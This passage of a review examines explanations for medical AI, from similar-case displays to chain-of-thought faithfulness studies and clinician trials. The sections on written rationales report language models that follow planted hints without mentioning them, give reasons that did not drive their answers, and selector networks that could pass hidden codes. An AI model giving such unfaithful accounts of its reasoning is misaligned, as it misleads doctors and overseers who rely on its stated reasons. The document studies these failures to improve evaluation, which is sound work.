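A screen has room for only a few cases, and the choice of which to show can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose that six of the ten patients most similar to a new one had cancer. If the software shows three patients who match its prediction of cancer, the doctor sees unanimous support. If it picked three of the ten at random, all three would have cancer only one time in six.

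Showing only the nearest cases has drawbacks. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue that software should choose cases for their usefulness, and warn that users may not see why a case is relevant. One alternative is to show a case that supports the prediction more strongly. If doctors want to know why a model rated a 60-year-old high-risk, a patient who was healthier in every respect but still died may persuade them more than a close match would.

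But a persuasive case is also easy to find when the prediction is wrong, especially in a large hospital. A safer display would fix the number of neighbours in advance, show all their outcomes, and include the nearest patient with the opposite outcome. In the example, the doctor would learn that six of the ten neighbours had cancer and could look at the record of one of the four who did not. The display should also show whether "cancer" is a patient's confirmed diagnosis or the network's prediction.

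### Rare diseases and patient privacy

A program that retrieves the five nearest cases will always return five, however unlike the new patient they are. If the training data include only two people with some rare disease, at least three of the five must have something else. The embedding may not place those two near a new patient who has the disease, because training mainly on common diseases does little to make a network preserve the features that distinguish a rare one.

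Showing how far each similar case is from the new patient would help. If 99% of training patients have a neighbour within 2 units and the new patient's nearest is 7 units away, the software can warn that it has no comparable case. The warning also casts doubt on the prediction, since the patient is probably unlike those the network was trained on. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence that the patient resembles them, because a network can give an unfamiliar image an embedding close to those of training images.

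Records of past performance have the same difficulty. If the AI was right about eight of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. Including more patients makes the estimate more precise, but the added patients are less similar.

Rare cases also create the greatest privacy risk. Removing the name from a displayed case may not hide the patient's identity if the record gives an unusual diagnosis, an age and a date of admission. Doctors may be allowed to consult such records inside the hospital that holds them, but a company that sells its model to other hospitals would have to send patient data with it. Prototype networks have the same problem, because their prototypes can be pieces of training images. Developers can use cases from patients who have consented, or show only counts of outcomes, which reveal less about patients but give the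 doctor less to examine.

### Similar cases as evidence about the patient

A similar case can be informative in Lipton's sense without explaining the model, and the most informative case may not be the one that best explains it. In the two-number example, patient B is the better explanation because the network gives B the same score. But if the first number reflects kidney function, and kidney function matters for this disease, then leaving it out of the prediction is an error, and patient A may be the better guide to what will happen to the new patient.

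Doctors who want evidence about the patient can choose the features that define similarity themselves, without using the embedding. Suppose a network predicts a 5% risk of death, but 10 of the 50 past patients most similar in age, breathing rate and blood pressure died, a rate of 20% (95% interval roughly 11% to 33%). The disagreement is a good reason to review the case, but it does not show which figure is right, because the network may have used other findings that put this patient at lower risk.

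The rate of an outcome among similar cases means little unless the outcomes are confirmed and the cases are selected fairly. A single case cannot give a rate, but it can suggest a diagnosis the doctor had not considered, which the doctor can then test for. It does not matter then why the software retrieved the case, because the test provides the evidence.

Past outcomes also depend on past treatment, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A list of similar asthma patients who survived could wrongly suggest that the next one can safely be sent home. Unlike a heat map or a Shapley value, however, the list lets a doctor check the patients' medical records, and a few of these would probably show that the patients had gone straight to intensive care.

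## Written rationales and whether they match the model's computation

A list of similar patients leaves the doctor to work out what they have in common with the new patient. A written rationale states the relevant features, for example "She is 78 and newly confused, so her risk is high." Doctors already explain their diagnoses to each other this way. But a rationale can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation, so a reader first needs to know how the text is connected to the prediction.

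### What ties the text to the prediction

Written rationales are least connected to a model's computation when a second model writes them. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) started with a network that detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. They froze this network and trained a text generator on the features it had computed for each region of the X-ray. A radiologist spent less than three hours labelling all 4,010 fractures in the data with a few descriptive terms. The team turned these labels into standard sentences that gave the fracture's location, how far the bone had shifted and whether it had broken into fragments.

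The same radiologist then checked the generator's sentences for 200 fractures. The sentences described the character of the fracture appropriately in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the original radiology reports, but were worse on location (90% against 99%). Five doctors scored explanations of 30 fractures from 1 to 10. On average, they gave heat maps 4.4, sentences 7.0 and the two together 8.8.

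These results show that the sentences were mostly accurate and that doctors found them plausible, but not that they were faithful to the classifier's computation, because the generator had learned only to reproduce a radiologist's description. In the earlier two-number embedding example, the final layer ignored the first number. If that number reflected how far a bone had shifted, a generator could correctly write "severely displaced" even though displacement did not affect the prediction. The generator also does not receive the classifier's prediction, so it could describe a fracture that the classifier had missed.

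A rationale is more closely tied to the model's computation if the model predicts only from the passages it displays. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together, one to select short passages of a text and the other to predict from those passages alone. Training did not require anyone to mark the right passages in advance, and it favoured selections that were short and coherent but still sufficient for the prediction. They tested the method on opinions in written reviews, but the same design could pick out "new confusion" and "oxygen 90%" from a hospital record, and a doctor would then know that the predicting network had received no other text.

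The selecting network, however, receives the whole record, so it could estimate the risk itself and then pass on "new confusion" for patients it rates as high-risk and "lives with daughter" for everyone else, including some who are confused. The predicting network would only have to learn this code. *This Reads Like That* (2023) reports that Jacovi and Goldberg raised this objection in later work and called such passages "Trojan explanations". They suggested that the model should first predict from the full text, then collect passages until these are enough to give the same prediction. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that restricting what the predicting network sees does not make the system interpretable, because the two networks can exchange signals that people do not notice. Leakage in concept bottleneck networks is a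 similar problem.

Large language models usually produce a chain of thought, which is a rationale set out as steps before the final answer. They generate text in small pieces and compute each piece from everything that came before it, so

answer = f(question, chain)

A model's answer may or may not depend on the reasoning it writes first. The question alone may in effect determine the answer, and the model may then write reasoning that leads to it. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

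Another approach keeps the language model out of the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions. A conventional program then uses these conditions to derive the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it, and a language model puts the result into words. The decision and the reasons therefore come from the same derivation. The translation is still opaque, but translation errors affected only 10 of 363 decisions in one test. With GPT-4.1 on another set of patients and trials, the system was right about 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the best matcher that used a language model alone. This design suits trial matching because the criteria are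 already written as a list, whereas few diagnoses follow from explicit rules.

### Deleting the evidence a rationale cites

For ordinary language models, researchers have to test whether the rationale matches the computation. The simplest test is to delete a fact that the rationale cites and run the model again. If the rationale cites "new confusion" as a reason for rating a 78-year-old patient high-risk, and the model still rates her high-risk after the phrase is deleted from her record, the confusion may not have affected the original rating.

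Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. This alters the question and leaves the model free to write new reasoning, although the researchers describe it as removing a reasoning step. Only about 10% of the replacements changed the answer.

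The reported figures imply that deletions harmed more of ChatGPT's answers than they improved. Afolabi and colleagues also concluded the opposite, but they were comparing rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. A deletion spoiled a correct answer about 5% of the time, or 4.6 questions, and repaired an incorrect one about 33% of the time, or 2.6 questions. The accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

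Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 MedQA questions, deleting the clinical concepts each model had cited. In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Deleting the facial features left its answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. Across all models and questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

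Because evidence can be redundant, neither 10% nor 23.3% measures the share of reasons that were faithful. The invented point score for pneumonia shows why, if we count 5 or more points as high risk. A patient with all five findings has 11 points. A rationale listing all five would describe the score's computation perfectly, but deleting any one leaves at least 8 points, so the test would count all five as unused. For the 78-year-old patient, who has 6 points, deleting her age or her confusion changes the answer, but deleting her low oxygen does not. The test would therefore score equally faithful rationales from the same model as 0 out of 5 for the first patient and 2 out of 3 for the second.

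Redundancy is probably common in exam questions, which often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same criticism of Afolabi and colleagues' test. Deleting several cited facts at once would reduce the problem.

Redundancy may also explain the main result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. When the models answered correctly, 21.2% of the concepts they cited were necessary, compared with 39.8% when they answered incorrectly. A question with many clues is easier to answer and less sensitive to losing one of them. Consistent with this, the share of necessary concepts was higher for harder questions. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then explain them in plausible clinical language.

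Chance is another possible explanation. Models that answered a repeated question less consistently also changed their answers more often after deletions (the rank correlation between consistency and necessity was −0.47). A model that alternates between two diagnoses on the same question will sometimes switch no matter what the researchers delete. Deleting irrelevant words from the same questions would show how much of the 23.3% came from this inconsistency.

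The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Bolla and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between models can be misleading. However, when they asked a single model the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs. The low overlap between models is about what one would expect from one model answering the same question twice, and may partly reflect differences in wording.

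### Planting a hint

Redundancy matters much less if researchers add something to the question instead of removing it. They add a cue that points to one of the answers, then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its rationale mentions the cue. If the cue changed the answer and the rationale does not mention it, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer.

Much of the early evidence against the faithfulness of chains of thought came from such tests. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often based their answers on a hint without mentioning it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the chains and found signs that they might be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

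Afolabi and colleagues planted hints such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" in their 100 medical questions.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Chose the option in a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
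| Mentioned the wrong hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A language model trained to follow instructions is likely to give weight to an explicit statement of the correct answer, so using such a hint is a less serious fault than leaving it out of the rationale. For example, a referral letter might contain the words "probable pneumonia", and a model might give the same diagnosis while citing only the patient's fever and X-ray report. The doctor would take this as an independent second opinion, although the model may have copied the diagnosis from the letter.

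Claude was more open about the hints than ChatGPT, but it also followed wrong hints slightly more often. The researchers searched the rationales for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain a rate close to zero.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer, and the models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that this sort of cue did influence models. Susceptibility therefore depends on the cue and the model, so a model that passes one hint test may still fail another.

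### Corrupting the chain

Researchers can also alter the chain itself by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a key word, then have the model continue from the altered text to an answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they removed or changed.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 language models on four collections of medical questions. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models it was within 1.6 percentage points. Changes to individual answers can cancel out in an average, but in at least one model, Qwen2.5-14B, replacing a decisive word in the chain changed no more than 1% of the answers. When nine of the models answered without any chain, the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points in favour of no chain.

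So most of the models did not need to write out their reasoning for these questions, though they may need to for harder tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, corrupted one step in each chain of reasoning, and counted how often the model then answered wrongly.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after corruption |
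|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of corruption does not explain the trend, since changing a number or an operation caused an error about 4% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% of the time in long arithmetic problems. The trend also appeared in a second small model and, more weakly, in a third that had been trained to reason and made fewer errors after corruption. A chain might therefore matter more in a puzzling hospital case than in a standard exam question, although none of these tasks was clinical.

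A chain of reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, a distinction Jia and Mu also make. In the hint experiment, a model could have followed every step it wrote but chosen those steps because of the hint.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current systems. Most of Xu and colleagues' models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and one was right only 24% of the time, close to guessing. Their three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, have newer successors, as do the models that Afolabi and colleagues tested. None of these clinical studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Such models may depend on their chains even less for routine questions, since GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without any chain, according to OpenAI's disclosure (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

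### Editing the question

In their main test, Xu and colleagues changed a clinically meaningful detail of the question rather than the chain of thought. They altered the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or replaced a word for severity with its opposite. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model wrote a new chain that still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it gave the same answer.

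They checked whether each new chain mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed. The results cover 11 models with public weights, because the researchers had not stored the chains of the three commercial models. The two figures in the last column and the first row add up as follows, with the 16.6% and 7.6% calculated by subtraction.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
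| Chain does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |

The 72.9% is the study's headline result, but most of those unchanged answers were reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that in 98.5% of them the original answer was still defensible, or at least the question had become ambiguous. Only the failure of the chains to mention the edits could count against the models. A language model that assessed the chains by meaning gave a similar figure, 74.3%, so the result was not an artefact of searching for particular words.

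Even so, a chain that omits a changed detail may be faithful if the model ignored that detail too. In the mountain sickness example, the model seems to have treated the question as the more familiar one about acute sickness, and its chain reflects that. A doctor who compared the chain with the question could spot the misreading.

The 16.6% are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the edit changed the answer and the chain gave no sign of it. The two clinicians reviewed 75 edited questions on which a model had changed its answer, and both judged the change harmful in 10. In one, the model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis as non-urgent after the researchers altered the patient's age or sex.

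Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that the chains do not drive the answer. They consider this a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would require the chain to misdescribe what did drive the answer.

A more direct test is to edit the patient's record so that the reasons in the model's rationale no longer apply. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* did this for patients whom language models had rejected for clinical trials. If a model rejected a patient because her cancer was not at stage IV, the edited record listed it as stage IV. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5 changed its decision to "eligible" in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. An older matching method, also run with GPT-4.1, did so in 26.6%.

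Redundancy among the stated reasons is a less likely explanation for the unchanged decisions here, because the edits were meant to remove all the stated obstacles together. But a language model wrote the edited records, and a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80% of them valid. Even if GPT-5 stood by its rejection on every invalid record, it would have changed its decision in only about 74% of the valid cases, leaving about a quarter in which its stated reasons were at best incomplete. The patients were also invented, and their records were simpler than those of real hospital patients.

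### Correct answers with wrong reasons

A model can give a "wrong reason" for a correct diagnosis in two senses. The reason may be medically false, or it may be true but have had no effect on the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* is about the second sense, and redundancy makes its figures hard to interpret.

Afolabi and colleagues planted correct hints that raised ChatGPT's score from 92 to 100 and Gemini's from 89 to 99, but the two models hardly ever mentioned the hints. About 18 answers therefore became correct because of something missing from the rationale, although the models might have got a few of them right on a second attempt without the hints.

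Afolabi and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had derived the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed. But accuracy fell substantially in every model, which suggests that some of the original correct answers came from recognising a familiar option.

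Evidence about medically poor reasoning is less direct. Jiang and colleagues review several studies that scored more than the final answer. In one, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases, stage by stage. The models did best at the final diagnosis and treatment plan, and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on, because they tended to settle on one too soon. In another, Ismail and colleagues scored models against clinicians' checklists for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. A third study, MedR-Bench, found that the steps in models' reasoning were mostly accurate but that crucial steps were missing.

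Omissions like these are harder for a doctor to notice than false statements, because every sentence in the rationale may be true. These studies do not report how often correct diagnoses come with wrong reasons. To measure this, doctors would have to review only the rationales for correct diagnoses and count both the false statements and the missing steps that mattered.

### Checking a rationale that may be unfaithful

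A doctor can treat a rationale as an argument about the patient, whatever process produced it. Suppose a model advises against a drug because "her potassium is 6.1 and this drug raises potassium". The doctor can look up the blood test and the drug. If both statements are right, the patient should probably not have the drug, even if the model reached its advice another way. Xu and colleagues also note that a chain that did not cause the answer may still help a reader check it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that rationales help predict a model's answers to related questions, so they can also carry some information about the model itself.

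Checking a model's reasons is more useful when wrong answers more often come with reasons that fail the check. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor who checks its reasons accepts them for 76 of those 80. If the doctor also accepts the reasons for 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an answer that passes the check is right 84% of the time (76 of 90), only slightly more than the 80% without it. If the doctor accepts only 4 of the 20, an answer that passes is right 95% of the time (76 of 80). Language models are good at writing plausible arguments for whatever answer they give, which makes the first case more likely. The check is most useful when the rationale contains specific facts the doctor can verify, such as a potassium level.

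Patients are much less able than physicians to judge a model's replies. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 medical questions posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. However, laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini replies that physicians rated as more accurate. These patterns are only suggestive because there were so few raters, most of them young or early in their careers.

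Afolabi and colleagues present the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but ratings of this kind measure only medical quality and plausibility.

Even a careful doctor cannot find an undisclosed influence by checking the model's stated reasons. If the model copied its diagnosis from the referral letter, every fact it cites about the fever and the X-ray may still be correct. A successful check for one patient also doesn't show that the model will be right about the next, because it may not rely on the reasons it states. To find out whether it does, developers need to run hint and editing tests on the model. The benefit to an individual patient depends on whether doctors take the time to check the reasons and catch the errors. Researchers have begun to study this, including in a randomised trial that gave radiologists chain-of-thought advice.

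## Experiments on what explanations do for people's judgement

A doctor can use an explanation to predict what a model will do, to notice that it is wrong, or to make a better decision, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a doctor has seen the graph in which the pneumonia model subtracts risk for asthma. She can predict that asthma will lower the next patient's score. To catch the error, she must also question why asthma would reduce risk, and the patient benefits only if she then keeps him in hospital. A doctor can also make better decisions without understanding a model, by following one that is usually right.

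### Predicting what a model will do

In a forward simulation test, people see a new case and say what the model will predict. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see a case and the model's prediction, and say what the model would predict if some detail were different. With the invented point score for pneumonia, people in a forward test would read about a new patient and give her predicted risk. In a counterfactual test, they would see that the 78-year-old patient's predicted risk is 20%, and say what it would be without the confusion. Anyone who can add up the score will get both right. Researchers also use these tests for models that nobody could calculate by hand, because a rough idea of how a model behaves may be enough to predict its output.

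People can pass a badly designed test of predicting a model's output without understanding the model. A LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test case can read the answer from it. And if a model is right 90% of the time, people can score 90% by solving the task themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by keeping the explained cases separate from the test cases and balancing the test cases between the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

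The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each participant studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. One model predicted whether a film review was positive, and the other used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, prototypes and a composite of several methods.

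Only two of the 20 comparisons in the main results were clearly positive. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (95% interval for the gain roughly 2 to 20). Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points from 63% (1 to 18). The other 18 comparisons were not significant, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance. Some of the gains may also have come from seeing the examples a second time.

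The participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them answer counterfactual questions. They rated the composite among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. Doctors surveyed about which explanation they like could therefore pick one that teaches them nothing about the model.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar gap with written rationales. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's rationale and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive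 but irrelevant detail in the rationale.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants. Hong and Roth tested both. Rationales improved the predictions of their stronger language model by about 15 percentage points and those of the weaker one by about 30, compared with 2 for people. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the averages for language models cover more rationales and the language models could decline to guess. But when Hong and Roth compared individual answers, a language model agreed with people on only about 60% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

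Language models can also predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to do this for text classifiers. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. This required them to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which they probably did because the same cases were difficult for both.

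Explanations had little room to help when the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth", and another with words such as "Professor", but the language model's average score was 0.712 with either. Explanations made more difference when the classification was hard, as with closely related emotions.

Poché and colleagues showed that the obvious remedy, replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2", rewards a different shortcut. They invented an explanation that only reveals the hidden name, for example by associating Class 1 with the word "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method they tested.

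The same problem would arise in medicine. A language model asked to predict a pneumonia classifier's output can diagnose pneumonia itself, so a high score would be poor evidence that the explanation would help a doctor. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, comparing against their give-away explanation, and using several language models. These steps would improve the test, but its results would still need checking against results from people.

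### Transparent models and overlooked errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can predict what it will do. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw a model with two inputs, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

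For each test apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

People who saw the weights of the two-input model had the smallest simulation errors, as the researchers expected. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model had the largest, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model's weights did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's output. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

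The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch an error. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which this rule gives far too high a price. Everyone who had a model estimated too high, but people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not, even though the flaw was visible on their screens as a large weight beside the word "bathrooms".

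A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual combination.

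The participants were laypeople, and the result comes mainly from one invented apartment. A doctor might notice a strange combination of findings sooner than a layperson notices a strange apartment. Hospital software could still flag unusual patients, or ask for the doctor's own estimate before it displays a prediction. Either measure would be easy to add and would not require an explanation of the model.

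Expertise in machine learning may not be enough to prevent such oversights. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, one that draws the curves of additive models and one that calculates Shapley values. Caruana, who had found the asthma pattern in an additive model's graph, was one of the researchers. Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the graphs showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

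### Why the share of wrong advice matters

The effect of explanations on decisions depends on how often the advice is right. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, then

accuracy = q × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Suppose doctors who are given no explanation are correct in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 50% of cases where it is wrong. A persuasive explanation that makes them follow the AI more often might change these figures to 90% and 30%.

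| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 78% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

The same explanation can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on which cases the researchers choose. If the AI's advice is always correct in an experiment, anything that makes people agree with it will look helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such an experiment and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance. A better explanation would raise accuracy when the AI is right without lowering it when the AI is wrong, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for each case.

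### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read vignettes, or short case descriptions, of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

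The Hospitalist reports that each participant saw nine vignettes: two without AI, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to predict a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that the model had used.

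| What the clinicians saw | Change from the accuracy without AI (73%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat map | about −9 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard models did good. Healthcare Dive reports that the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that was not significant.

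These heat maps should have been unusually useful, because they often highlighted something irrelevant. For patients over 80, some highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model's prediction was based on the patient's age, and discount it. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for such a bias. The COVID-19 researchers described earlier, who used heat maps successfully, already knew from other tests that something was wrong.

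Like the crude heat maps, better-made ones have failed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so flaws in an explanation algorithm could not have affected them. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked at such explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

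### Explanations of one X-ray and of a whole disease

The form of an explanation can also influence doctors without their noticing. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared local explanations, which point to features of the patient's own X-ray, with global ones, which use prototypes to show the appearance the AI generally associates with a disease. Healthcare in Europe reports that 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant.

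Prinster and colleagues found that physicians who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw prototypes, according to the summary by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Prinster and colleagues concluded that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when physicians were unaware of the effect. Asking physicians is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether an explanation influenced them.

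Being more receptive to advice helps only when the advice is right. In a statement from the RSNA, the society that published the study, Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warned about relying too much on "whatever the computer tells us". Because the assistant was simulated, the experiment could not test which form of explanation would be more faithful to a real model.

Different explanations may expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, but not how the system combined the lesions into a stage. To choose one explanation, a hospital would have to know which kind of mistake its model makes. Otherwise it would have to show several and risk overloading radiologists.

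### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Doctors who receive a prediction and an explanation together may do better because of the prediction alone. A study of 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most reliable in their review, measured the effect of each separately. The surgeons' accuracy in reading 25 brain MRI scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% after they saw an AI prediction, and 88.5% after they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the heat map did not add a significant improvement.

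Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% changed for the worse. Across 875 readings, a gain of 0.8 percentage points is about seven more correct answers. If every change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, surgeons changed only about 18 answers, 12 or 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse, so the heat maps left most of their opinions unchanged.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used the same three steps for a treatment decision. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared these with the doses that three specialists had recommended. At least a week passed between steps.

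| | Average error (insulin units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

For accuracy, only the difference between the top and bottom rows was significant, so the study does not show that the explanation itself improved the doses. It may have helped, since its apparent benefit was as large as that of the AI dose, but eight clinicians are too few to tell. The improvement came mainly from the four junior clinicians. Everyone became more confident, including the senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

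In ten further cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled its explanation without telling the clinicians, so that the listed reasons no longer made medical sense. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians read explanations, and that bad ones can make good advice less useful. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the loss may be because clinicians reasonably became less confident when the explanation made no sense.

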